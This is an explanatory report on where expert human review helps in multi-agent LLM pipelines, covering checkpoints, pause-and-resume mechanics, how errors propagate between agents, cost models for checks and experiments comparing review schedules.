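# Expert input at chosen steps of multi-agent LLM pipelines: where it helps and what it costs in autonomy

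## Pipelines of agents and the ways an expert can enter them

A multi-agent LLM pipeline is a set of AI agents that carry out a task in stages, each using the output of earlier stages. A large language model (LLM) is the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. An agent is an LLM that takes actions toward a goal, given a role, instructions and usually tools such as a search engine or a database.

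A pipeline can run unattended, but many designers want an expert, a person who knows the field, to take part at certain steps. The argument for this has four premises: errors change form as they pass from agent to agent, some steps matter more than others, experts can catch and correct errors in the work they see, and experts have too little time to check everything. If all four hold, a few well-placed interventions should help more than a single review of the finished product and take less expert time than reviewing every step. They also reduce the system's autonomy, meaning how much of the task, in steps or in time, it completes without waiting for a person.

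### A pipeline that writes a financial report

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) describes a pipeline of four agents simple enough to serve as a running example. The researcher extracts exact figures from a company's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The analyst computes year-on-year changes and ratios. The writer turns the analysis into 300 to 500 words of prose, and the reviewer checks the prose for internal consistency. Each of these jobs is called a stage. All four agents run on the same small model, GPT-4o mini, with different instructions.

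A handoff is the point where one agent's output becomes the next agent's input. At each handoff in this pipeline, the agent passes on only text. Neither the analyst nor the reviewer sees the filing. If the researcher reports Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion, the later agents build on the wrong number, and the reviewer has no filing to check it against.

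The orchestrator controls which agent runs next and what it receives, and it pauses the pipeline to wait for a person. Here it is ordinary program code with a fixed order, written in LangGraph, LangChain's framework for agent workflows. In other systems the orchestrator is itself an agent, which can send work back or skip a stage.

### The forms of expert input

*LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, sorts what people contribute into information the agent lacks, feedback on its output, and control, which means overriding, redirecting or halting it. The survey also sorts feedback by whether people give it before, during or after the task. Applying these categories to a pipeline with stages and handoffs, and adding stored knowledge, gives six forms of expert input.

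| Form of input | Example in the financial pipeline | Does the pipeline wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance before work starts | An accountant names the filings to use and the ratios that matter | Only at the start |
| Checkpoint between stages | The accountant compares the researcher's figures with the filing before the analyst gets them | Yes, on every run |
| Correction or takeover during a stage | The accountant stops the analyst and redoes a ratio by hand | Only if the expert steps in |
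| Answer to an agent's question | The researcher finds two cost figures and asks which to use | Yes, when the agent asks |
| Final review | The accountant reads the report before it goes out | Yes, at the end |
| Expertise stored in advance | The analyst's instructions include the accountant's rules on restated figures | No |

A checkpoint is a point, chosen by the designer before the run, where the pipeline stops until a person has checked its output. If the check is done automatically instead, this report calls it an automatic check. An escalation occurs when the agent itself decides during the run to stop and pass a question or a case to a person.

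*Multi-Agent LLM Pipeline for Systems Engineering Automation* (Padubrin, Kulzer and Guerocak, 2026) describes a pipeline for car software that relies on configurable checkpoints. Engineers can approve, reject or modify the intermediate results of requirements analysis, compliance assessment, code generation and test creation.

How much an expert contributes depends on the type and scope of the feedback as well as the form of input. Zou and colleagues contrast evaluative feedback, such as a rating, with corrective feedback, such as an edit. An edit takes more effort than a rating, which takes seconds, but it shows the agent much more clearly what to change. Specific comments are also easier to act on than general ones. The comment "the cost figure in paragraph two is wrong" identifies an error the pipeline can fix, while "this report is weak" doesn't show where the problem is.

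Expert input also divides into validation, which judges existing work, and guidance, which adds information or sets direction. A rough test is whether the input would make sense before the agents had produced anything, as guidance like "compare Boeing with Airbus" would and validation like "this figure is wrong" would not. An expert can give both at once, as when the accountant rejects a draft and adds that it should have used operating margin. If the pipeline offers only approve and reject buttons, the accountant has no way to give that guidance. The distinction matters because a report can pass every check on its figures and still answer the wrong question.

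### People who must approve and people who watch

Expert input of this kind is usually called *human in the loop*, a term writers use loosely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply it to any system in which people take an active part, whether by validating output, making decisions or labeling data. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) defines three narrower, more useful terms. A human in the loop approves every consequential action before it runs. A human on the loop monitors through alerts or a dashboard and intervenes in exceptional cases. When the human is out of the loop, the agent acts alone with occasional guidance.

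The first two differ in what happens when the expert does nothing. If the accountant is at lunch, a report that needs the accountant's approval waits, while one the accountant only monitors goes out.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) treats autonomy as a setting of the software around the model, which an operator can adjust for each task and tool. An agent might need approval to send a report to clients but not to read a filing. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that mix people and agents, varies this setting. At full automation, the agent cannot ask for clarification, feedback or approval, and its instructions do not mention any people it could contact. At a setting with more human involvement, it can ask, and medium- and high-risk actions go to a person.

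Two cases are hard to fit to these definitions. In the first, the accountant gets so many requests that she clicks "approve" without reading them. Mitchell and colleagues discuss this as "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. The pipeline still pauses and the log still shows a human approval, but this is not a checkpoint in the sense above, because nobody checked anything. The detection rate, which is the share of errors present at a step that a check finds, is zero. Error survival, the share of errors that reach the final output uncorrected, is the same as it would be without her, and the pipeline is still delayed. An accountant who does read the requests may do little better because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. A human step in a system diagram is therefore weak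 evidence of expert input. Better evidence would include what the person saw and how often they rejected a request.

In the second case, the accountant writes a rubric for a sound cost analysis, and a model grades every draft against it. The pipeline uses her knowledge of what good work looks like without her judging each draft, and the rubric may not cover a restatement she didn't foresee. This counts as stored expertise, and the grading model is a stand-in. A stand-in is retrieval, a stored correction, a domain model or an automatic checker used where a live expert might have been. It differs from a proxy expert, a stronger language model that plays the human expert in an experiment. Findings from proxy experts apply to people only to the extent that people would have given the same answers.

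### How a pipeline pauses and resumes

A reviewer may take a minute or three days to answer, so the program cannot simply hold everything in memory until then. LangChain's *Interrupts*, a page of the LangGraph documentation, sets out how that framework handles the wait. For the accountant's check on the researcher's figures it would go like this:

1. The researcher finishes, and the run reaches a line of code that calls for a pause.
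2. LangGraph saves the state of the run (the figures so far and the position in the pipeline) under an identifier.
3. It returns a request to the program that started the run, which shows it to the accountant.
4. The run waits, with no time limit.
5. The accountant answers. The program loads the saved state by its identifier, and the answer becomes available to the step that paused.

In LangGraph, the saved state is called a "checkpoint". To avoid confusion, we call it a snapshot here and use "checkpoint" only for a point of review.

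The third step matters a lot because the designer chooses what goes into the request. An accountant who sees $71.2 billion next to the relevant page of the filing can check the figure against its source, which the figure alone doesn't allow.

LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* documentation lists four ways a reviewer can answer when an agent proposes using a tool, such as one that sends an email. *Approve* runs the action as proposed. *Edit* changes its details first, for example the recipient. *Reject* skips it and returns the reviewer's reason to the model. *Respond* gives the model the reviewer's message as if it were the tool's result, which suits an agent that has asked a question. However, a reviewer who uses *respond* to refuse an action leaves the model with what looks like a successful result. A heavy edit can lead the model to rethink its approach and run the tool again. If a designer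 makes the pause conditional, the software tests the condition again on resuming, and if the result differs, it runs the tool and ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection.

Resuming a paused pipeline can repeat work that was already done. In LangGraph, the paused step restarts from its beginning, so any code before the pause runs twice. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested what happens to finished work after an interruption in five agent frameworks and found that no two behaved alike. One of them, CrewAI, is documented as resuming without rerunning completed work, yet Khan observed it rerunning completed steps that had outside effects. When several processes answered the same pause at once, the action behind it usually ran once for each of them, so a single approval of a payment could trigger several transfers. *Work Agents* (2026) recommends that a resuming agent check what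 has happened in the outside world before deciding whether to retry.

### Going back to an earlier stage

Sometimes the reviewer finds an error that came from an earlier step. For example, an accountant reading the writer agent's draft might see that the researcher agent took figures from the wrong year. Editing the draft would be pointless, and the pipeline has to return to the research step.

Snapshots make this possible. According to LangChain's *Use time-travel* documentation, a user can pick an earlier snapshot and either replay the run from there or change the saved state first and start a new branch. Stages before the snapshot keep their results. Later stages run again, including their calls to the model, which may give different output. Pauses in those stages also trigger again, so if the accountant had already approved the analyst's ratios, she must review a new set. LangGraph keeps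 the old history alongside the new branch, whereas *MechFoundry* (2026), a system for engineering analysis, discards the steps after the gate to which the user returns, but neither method can recall an email that has already been sent.

A raw rollback requires the expert to know the pipeline's internals well enough to choose the right snapshot. *One-Eval* (Shen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives that choice to an agent. It turns a plain-language request, such as one to test a model's general knowledge, into a runnable evaluation. It selects benchmarks, downloads and configures them, picks metrics and writes a report. After proposing benchmarks, it pauses and shows the user the list with short reasons. The user can approve the list, edit it, refine the request or add their own dataset.

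An agent with the name HumanInTheLoopAgent then interprets the user's reply. Its input includes a description of every stage, the inputs and outputs so far, the warning that caused the pause, and a list of stages to which it may return. It must produce a decision in a fixed format with four fields:

- whether to continue or go back;
- the stage to go back to, if any;
- any changes to the saved state;
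- whether the rule that triggered this pause should stop triggering it in future.

The agent should return to the stage that parses requests if the user says that the system misread the request, and to the benchmark search if the user finds the benchmarks unreasonable.

This means the expert doesn't have to learn how the pipeline works. But the correction now passes through a language model, which could choose the wrong stage or lose part of what the user meant. The list of permitted stages limits how often the model can choose the wrong one. The fourth field looks riskier because it can turn one approval into a standing permission, and a model infers whether the user intended that.

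Shen and colleagues did not measure what the pauses add. In their main experiment, they ran 100 requests with no human edits, stopping just before the evaluation. The system found at least one candidate benchmark for 99 requests, and for 84 it produced a full plan with correct settings and metrics, in a median of 11.4 minutes. A person would have had something to repair in the other 16 cases. But that count leaves out plans that run but test the wrong thing, which the first pause is meant to catch.

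### How often public workflows include a person

Frameworks make a pause easy to add. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) examined how often people add one. They collected 6,003 public workflow templates that use language models. The templates came from n8n, an open-source platform where users build automations by connecting boxes on a screen, and many are simpler than the financial pipeline. The researchers followed the connections from each language-model step for up to six steps to see whether the output could reach an external action, such as sending a message or adding a database entry, and which steps came in between.

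| What stands between the model and an external action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A human approval step | 167 | 2.78% |
| Program logic, such as a condition or a format check | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Nothing detected | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| No external action found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No traceable model step | 372 | 6.20% |

Of the 4,268 workflows in which the model's output can reach an external action, 3.9% have human approval. Tang and colleagues classed a whole workflow as human-gated if one path had approval, even if other paths had none, which inflates the figure. They also required strong signs of an approval step and disregarded words like "review" by themselves, which could lower it. For example, a workflow that saves a draft email for somebody to read and send may contain no approval step, although a person decides whether to send it. The method looked only for people who stand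 between a model and an external action, so it does not count experts who set direction at the start.

The templates are also a biased sample, because users publish them as examples and demonstrations, and a bank's private workflows may look quite different. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* reports human approval in 36% of a public corpus of agent loops, concentrated where actions are destructive, financial or external, or affect production systems. The two public collections differ so widely that neither figure should be treated as a general rate. The n8n figure does support the narrower claim that people who share automations on that platform seldom build in an explicit approval.

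Two of the templates that Tang and colleagues examined closely show where a pipeline can include a human reviewer. In the first, a model improves a text that a user has submitted, and a reviewer gets an approval request by Slack or email. Approval publishes the text, rejection sends it down a separate path, and if nobody answers in time, the request goes to a manager. In the second, a model reads invoices, and code cleans up its output, looks for duplicates and compares the result with existing records. Only ambiguous cases reach a reviewer, who marks the invoice as paid or unpaid or archives it. The checks do not fully compare the extracted fields with the original invoice, so a misread amount can enter the database without human review if the result is well formed and matches no earlier record.

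## How errors pass between agents and what a check is worth

### The compounding arithmetic and its limits

The usual argument for checking a pipeline before its end starts by multiplying the success rates of its steps. If a task takes ten steps and an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, it gets all ten right in 0.95^10, or about 60%, of runs. At 99% per step, the chance of a flawless run drops below one half at 69 steps. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states that this calculation holds when the steps fail independently and the final answer is right if and only if every step is right.

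In *Less Is More* (2026), a study of chatbots for static analysis (examining program code without running it), an agent with tools gave the right result in 25.0% of trials on the model Qwen 72B, while another design reached 58.3%. The paper suggests that errors compounding across steps are a reason, since the agent took 4.8 steps on average and 90% accuracy per step would give roughly 59% overall. That is still far above 25.0%, which compounding alone would produce only if per-step accuracy were about 75%. The paper acknowledges that the experiment did not isolate the effect.

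Agents also repair some of their errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs of single agents on desktop and web tasks. The agents fixed 725 of these errors without help (54.8% of the errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% of the errors on web tasks). The median repair took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, though the slowest took 78. The multiplication is too pessimistic for errors like these, because a run with a wrong step can still succeed.

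Repairing only some of the errors seems to help little. The agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they fixed every error, 18.0% where they fixed some, and 20.6% where they fixed none. Easy tasks probably make both repair and completion more likely, so the repairs may not have caused the difference. Still, one unrepaired error often seems to be enough to make a task fail.

The multiplication is too optimistic in another respect, because one error can make the next more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which planting wrong outputs in a model's history lowered its accuracy on later steps. The paper also gives a simple mathematical model of long runs. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if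 they never recover from an error, compared with about 60% if they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step. These parameters were chosen for illustration, but the results show how much survival can depend on repair.

Whether a pipeline repairs its own errors depends on what the later agents can see. The agents that Duan and colleagues studied got feedback from the screen or the web page, so an agent that typed an airport code into the address bar could notice the mistake. The writer in the financial pipeline gets only the analyst's text, so the repair rates of single agents probably don't carry over to handoffs.

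Evidence from real multi-agent failures supports this, with reservations. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error behind the failure typically entered 18% of the way through the run and surfaced much later. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. That last finding is weaker than it sounds because the sample contains only failures and the annotation traces each one to the earliest error that led to it, so an error that the agents had fully repaired could not appear.

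### From a wrong figure to an approved explanation

Singh and Pawar planted errors, which let them follow each one from handoff to handoff. They used 140 expert-annotated questions about real company filings from FinanceBench. After the researcher agent had finished, a program changed two or three numbers in its output for each question, 346 in all. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

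The false Boeing figure, $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion, shows how such an error changes as it passes between agents. In the researcher's text, anyone with the filing can check the figure against one line. The analyst then computes a rise of 8.3%, which implies a cost of about $65.7 billion the year before. If that earlier figure is right, the true cost fell by about 4%. To find the error after the analyst's step, a checker needs the figures for both years and has to redo the calculation.

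The writer describes the rise as "significant cost headwinds" and attributes it to supply chain disruptions, although the increase never happened. The reviewer finds the text consistent and approves it as well structured and soundly reasoned. An accountant who catches the number at this point also has to remove the explanation, which is why fixing errors tends to take more work at later stages.

Singh and Pawar checked for the planted errors after each stage in two ways. GPT-4o, acting as a judge without access to the filings, flagged claims that looked suspicious. A program compared numbers with reference values, including those in the researcher's text before the tampering.

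| Output examined | Model judge | Number matcher | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest drop comes when the analyst turns raw figures into changes and ratios. The reviewer edits little and makes almost no difference. Together, the two instruments missed 23.7% of the errors in the final output.

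The percentages are shares of all 346 planted errors, including those whose false figure was no longer in the text. In a later experiment without checks, 39.3% of the false figures had dropped out by the end, and a judge cannot flag a missing number. Some of the fall from 72.0% to 50.9% may therefore reflect omitted figures rather than errors that had become harder to spot. Omission can still do harm, since the writer might drop the $71.2 billion and keep the 8.3%. Singh and Pawar describe the loss of detectability as nearly irreversible, but at least one instrument found 70.5% of the errors at every stage.

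They also tried other models as judges of the researcher's raw output, where the errors are easiest to see. Detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5. Every model found false percentages more often than false dollar amounts, because a large company's costs can be 15% off and still look plausible, even to an accountant who doesn't have the filing.

### Automatic checks at every handoff

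In their main experiment, Singh and Pawar ran the pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash under three conditions. A program did all the checks by comparing numbers with reference values, without a person or a language model. When a check at a handoff found a mismatch, the program added a correction to the text, with an instruction for the next agent to use it.

| | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
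|---|---|---|---|
| False figures surviving in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Internal consistency, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that when you verify matters more than whether you verify. The experiment doesn't quite support this, because the end check ran after the last agent, so it could detect errors but no later agent could correct them. It couldn't have lowered error survival, so the 2.3-point difference between it and no check is presumably variation between runs. The gap between 58.4% and 16.2% thus mixes the effect of checking early with the effect of being able to correct errors at all. A fairer comparison would let the end check send the report back. That might have removed many of the errors, since the number matcher in the earlier experiment still found 67.1% of the planted errors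 in the reviewer's output.

The loss in quality is uncertain for a similar reason. The consistency score with checks at every handoff is 0.51 below the score with an end check, but only 0.23 below the score with no check. The end-check and no-check pipelines are in effect the same, yet their scores differ by 0.28. There is some direct evidence that the checks did damage, though. In 87 of the 266 cases they caught, the false value disappeared but the next agent never put in the right one, which left the analysis incomplete. Only one of the 266 interventions rejected a correct value, so false alarms were not the problem. The score measures only consistency, so a fluent report loses no points for relying on a false figure.

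The check after the researcher caught 75.4% of the errors. All three checks together caught 76.9%, so the two later ones found only five errors that the first had missed. Singh and Pawar therefore recommend investing in the first handoff and consider the last one hard to justify on a limited budget.

Their stage-by-stage counts complicate that advice. The first check flagged three quarters of the false figures, but 70.2% of all the false figures were still in the analyst's output, compared with 92.2% without checks. The share fell to 24.6% only in the writer's text, after a further check (65.9% without checks). The analyst apparently kept many figures that the program had already flagged, perhaps sometimes next to the correction, and repeating the correction seems to have helped. No condition used only the first check, so its effect on how many false figures survive is unknown.

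Singh and Pawar also predict survival by multiplying the shares of errors that escape each check (0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%), and compare the result with the measured survival of 16.2%. A more direct comparison is with the share of errors that no check caught, which was 23.1%, more than twice the prediction. Multiplying works only if an error that slips past one check has the usual chance of being caught by the next, and here the misses overlapped. A number in a format that the matcher can't read will escape it every time, and an accountant who misunderstands a rule may miss the same error at three checkpoints.

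The experiment is also limited because every error began with the researcher, which favors early checks, and every error was a wrong number. Among the failures that Wang and colleagues examined, 42% started with a wrong decision made on adequate information, such as a bad plan, and 26% started with something an agent had made up. A human expert might find the bad plans that a number matcher would miss, but the experiment didn't test how often.

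### Errors in teams with other structures

Many multi-agent systems have structures other than a chain. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, across six benchmarks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The study held the tools, instructions and computing budget constant.

| Architecture | How the agents work together | Error amplification in traces | Mean success |
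|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Agents work in parallel, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralized | Agents debate with each other | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs agents that also message each other | 5.1 | 45.2% |
| Centralized | An orchestrator cross-checks the agents' work | 4.4 | 46.3% |

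The amplification figures estimate, from records of the runs, how much extra work coordination failures caused. They do not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of team to single-agent task failures at only about 1.1 to 1.3, and the mean success rates in the table imply 1.18 for independent teams and close to 1 for the others. In their statistical model, trace amplification alone did not significantly predict performance.

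The comparison suggests that cross-checking helps with particular errors. Agents lost track of earlier information in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases when working alone and in 8.3% under a centralized orchestrator. The centralized teams also used almost four times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as a single agent. Whether they improved results depended mostly on the task. They raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1% on financial analysis, where agents could examine filings, news and operations in parallel, but halved it on a planning game in which each move depends on the last.

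A central agent can also spread errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models errors in a team as an epidemic that grows at first if β × ρ > δ. β is the rate at which one agent passes an error to another, δ is the rate at which agents recover, and ρ measures how densely the agents are connected (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links). In its experiments, errors quickly took over teams that were densely connected or relayed messages through a hub. This fits the results of Kim and colleagues if the important factor is whether the hub checks what it relays. In a strictly one-way chain like the financial pipeline, ρ is zero, and an error travels to the end once without returning to earlier agents.

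Chains have a different weakness because the right information has only one route. Wang and colleagues cite a fault-injection study of 29,000 runs in which flat teams kept a 53% success rate despite faults in the messages between agents, while sequential and hierarchical teams kept about 3%. The flat teams had an alternative path that preserved the evidence.

### The value of a checkpoint

A checkpoint is worth having if it saves more than it costs. Let *p* be the chance that the work contains an error when it reaches the checkpoint, and *d* the chance that the check detects that error. Let *L* be the loss if the error ships, *R* the cost of rework if the check finds it, and *C* the cost of the review.

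Without the checkpoint, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the operator always pays *C*, pays *R* when the check finds an error, and still suffers *L* when the check misses one. The expected cost is then *C* + *pdR* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Subtracting this from *pL* gives the value of the checkpoint:

**value = p × d × (L − R) − C**

An example for the financial pipeline assumes a 0.4 chance of error, a loss of 100 and a review cost of 4. The detection figures are rounded from Singh and Pawar, and all the other numbers are invented. Fixing an error takes more work as more text comes to depend on it.

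| Check placed after | Detection | Rework cost | Value if it is the only check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 0.75 | 5 | 24.5 |
| Analyst | 0.52 | 15 | 13.7 |
| Writer | 0.11 | 30 | −0.9 |

Rearranging the formula shows that a check breaks even when the chance of an error is *C* / (*d* × (*L* − *R*)). The check after the researcher is worth making if more than 5.6% of runs contain an error at that point. The threshold is 9% for the check after the analyst and 52% for the one after the writer.

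So far, the example assumes that every error the check misses or never sees reaches the final output. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, only 60.7% of the false figures reached the final report when nobody checked. If the others did no harm, the expected loss from an error is 60.7 instead of 100, and the value of the check after the researcher falls from 24.5 to 12.7. The formula also assumes that the reviewer raises no false alarms and correctly fixes the errors they catch, which people don't always do. It leaves out the time the pipeline spends waiting, unless *C* includes it.

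An automatic check uses tokens that could have gone into doing the work better. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models a handoff in which a fixed budget has to cover the summary, the next agent's work, the verifier and one retry. In that model, even a check with a high detection rate is justified only if the verified step, with less budget for the work itself, fails no more often than an unverified step with the full budget.

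### Overlapping misses and errors that start late

The values in the table can't be added up, because once there is a check after the researcher, a check after the analyst is worth only the additional errors it catches. If the two checks' misses were independent, the second would catch 52% of the quarter of errors that the first let through, and its value would fall from 13.7 to 0.4. If the misses overlapped as much as Singh and Pawar's did, the later checks together would add 1.5 points of detection. Even if all of that were credited to the check after the analyst, its value would be −3.5.

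This calculation counts only errors found for the first time. If the analyst often ignores corrections, as the stage-by-stage counts suggest, a check that repeats a correction has value not included in the −3.5.

It also leaves out errors that begin with the analyst. Suppose that in 20% of runs the analyst makes a mistake of its own, such as dividing by the wrong year's revenue. No check on the researcher's output can find this mistake. If the check after the analyst detects 52% of such mistakes, its value rises from −3.5 to 5.4. With these numbers, its value reaches zero when the analyst introduces errors in about 8% of runs, and is positive above that rate.

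Wang and colleagues examined 95 failures. In 26 of them, a second error, causally independent of the first, also reached the final result. In another eight, the second fault was in the software around the agents. Fixing the earliest error might not have prevented those failures.

The figure of −0.9 also undervalues the check after the writer. Singh and Pawar report each check's detection as a share of all 346 errors, although only 24.6% of the false figures were still in the text when the last check ran. Assuming a check can only catch figures that are still there, the three checks found about 78%, 74% and 43% of the false figures they could have found. Without earlier checks, more false figures would have reached the later ones. If those detection rates held, a single check after the analyst would be worth about 19 in the example, and a single check after the writer about 4. The writer can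 also introduce errors that no earlier check could have caught, like the invented supply chain explanation.

Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, model a longer chain in which every agent can add errors. Each agent corrupts its output with probability *g*. It also passes on any error in its input unless a check catches the error, which happens with probability *ρ*. Along the chain, the share of corrupted outputs settles at *g* / (*g* + *ρ* − *gρ*). The table shows this share at *g* = 0.1.

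| Steps | No checks | 20% caught at each step | 60% caught at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 29% | 16% |
| 25 | 93% | 36% | 16% |
| 100 | 100% | 36% | 16% |

The column without checks repeats the earlier compounding arithmetic. Even a weak check, applied at every step, stops corruption from growing with the length of the chain. But a perfect check on inputs still leaves 10% of outputs corrupted, because the last agent can make an error after the check. These results come from a mathematical model that Anand and Singh tested only in simulation. The model assumes that errors are independent and that work is either entirely right or entirely wrong.

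Their rule for when a better check is worthwhile resembles the formula above, with an extra factor of 1 − *g*, because clean input is worth less if the next agent is likely to spoil the result anyway. If one error ruins a report, and the analyst goes wrong by itself in a fifth of runs, a check on the researcher loses a fifth of its benefit. Errors that start late therefore strengthen the case for checking late rather than early.

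### What inspection theory proved for factories

Operations researchers have studied where to put inspections on a production line since the 1960s. In *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, Lindsay and Bishop (1964) varied both the location of inspections and the share of items inspected, and proved that the total cost of inspection and scrap is lowest when each stage has either full inspection or none. The cost changes in proportion to the number of items inspected, so if inspecting one more item saves money, inspecting the rest does too.

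With three possible checks, the result leaves only eight plans to consider, few enough to compare by hand. For longer lines, Lindsay and Bishop used dynamic programming, which finds the best plan stage by stage without trying every combination. Their method applies when the factory must meet a set quality level or when each defect that leaves the factory costs the same amount.

In the worked example, with overlapping misses and no late errors, the best of the eight plans is a single check after the researcher, worth 24.5. If the analyst adds errors in 20% of runs, a second check after the analyst brings the total to 29.9.

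Later work relaxed some of the early models' assumptions. White (1969), in *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort*, covered lines where inspection effort is limited, as it usually is with experts. Eppen and Hurst (1974), in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, dropped the assumption that inspectors never make mistakes and found that a simple division into cases to inspect and cases to leave alone is usually, but not always, best. Anand and Singh found something similar with agents; in their work, 9 of 500 randomly generated cases broke the simple pattern that held in their restricted model. Raz surveyed the field in 1986, and Raz and Kaspi (1991), in *Location and sequencing of imperfect inspection operations in serial multi-stage production systems*, added repair errors to production and inspection errors.

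White's model assumes that defects arise independently at each stage with a known probability, and neither assumption fits agents well. A factory can measure that probability because it makes thousands of identical parts, but a pipeline handles varied tasks, and its error rates can change when the operator switches to a new LLM. The errors aren't independent either, since a wrong output can lower accuracy on later steps and agents built on the same LLM may share weaknesses.

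Errors in agent pipelines also behave differently from manufacturing defects. A scratch on a car door may get painted over, but it remains a scratch, whereas an agent's error can turn into a false claim about something else at a later step. Agents can also drop or repair an error without help. And when an expert sends work back, the agent may introduce new errors when rewriting it, so a model for agents would need something like Raz and Kaspi's repair errors.

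The all-or-nothing result assumes that items cannot be told apart before inspection. Pipeline runs often differ visibly, for instance when the researcher reports two conflicting cost figures, and then it can be better to check only some of them. The result also assumes that every defect does equal harm, which is doubtful too. One wrong figure may discredit a report, so catching only one of two errors may do little good.

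The method is still useful without the theorems. An operator can plant known errors at every stage of a pipeline, including the late ones, and record which errors each combination of checks removes from the final output. Those measurements would replace the least certain numbers in the example, but the operator would need to repeat them whenever the model or instructions change.

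## Experiments that place expert review at different steps

Few groups have measured how much expert input helps at each step of a working pipeline. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed attempt in *AutoResearchClaw*. AutoResearchClaw is a pipeline of agents that turns a research idea, usually in machine learning, into a finished paper. It has 23 stages in eight phases.

| Phase | Stages | Expert input in the six-point mode |
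|---|---|---|
| Scoping | 1 topic, 2 breakdown of the problem | |
| Literature | 3 search strategy, 4 collection, 5 screening, 6 extraction | 5 |
| Synthesis | 7 gaps in the literature, 8 hypotheses | 8 |
| Design | 9 experiment design, 10 code, 11 resource planning | 9 |
| Execution | 12 experiment run, 13 repair and refinement | |
| Analysis | 14 result analysis, 15 decision to proceed, refine or change direction | 14 |
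| Writing | 16 outline, 17 draft, 18 review by agents, 19 revision | 17 |
| Finalization | 20 quality gate, 21 archive of lessons, 22 export, 23 citation check | 20 |

At stage 8, three agents with opposed roles (an innovator, a pragmatist and a contrarian) argue over possible hypotheses, and a fourth combines their views. A similar panel debates the results at stage 14. After stage 15, the pipeline may return to an earlier stage.

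### Seven schedules of expert input

Liu and colleagues ran the pipeline on ten topics in each of seven modes, for 70 runs in all. Each paper got a quality score from 1 to 10, and a score of 5 or more counted as acceptance.

| Mode | Stages with expert input | Interventions | Valid runs | Mean quality | Accepted, share of valid runs | Accepted, out of ten topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | None | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 25.0% | 2 |
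| Gate-Only | 5, 9, 20 | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 50.0% | 5 |
| CoPilot | 5, 8, 9, 14, 17, 20 | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 |
| Thorough | Eight phase boundaries | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 50.0% | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | 5, 8, 9 | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | 14, 17, 20 | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 50.0% | 3 |

The last column is recalculated from the others because Liu and colleagues report acceptance as a share of valid runs, which makes a mode that often fails to finish look better than it is. For example, Post-Experiment and Step-by-Step both have 50% acceptance, but ten starting ideas would yield three acceptable papers with Post-Experiment and five with Step-by-Step.

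CoPilot still comes first, with 7 papers against 5 each for Gate-Only and Step-by-Step and 2 for Full-Auto. With ten runs per mode, a two-paper lead is small. If two modes were equally good, a gap at least as large as 7 against 5 would arise by chance about 65% of the time under Fisher's exact test, and one at least as large as 7 against 2 would arise 7% of the time.

The lead in quality is more convincing. On topics where both modes finished, CoPilot scored 2.16 points above Step-by-Step and 3.21 above Full-Auto, so its lead isn't just a result of leaving out hard topics on which it failed. Failed runs still matter to users, though. Assuming the means cover only valid runs, as the acceptance rates do, counting invalid runs as zero lowers CoPilot's score to 5.8, close to Step-by-Step at 5.2 and Gate-Only at 5.0. The other four modes fall to between 3.0 and 3.4.

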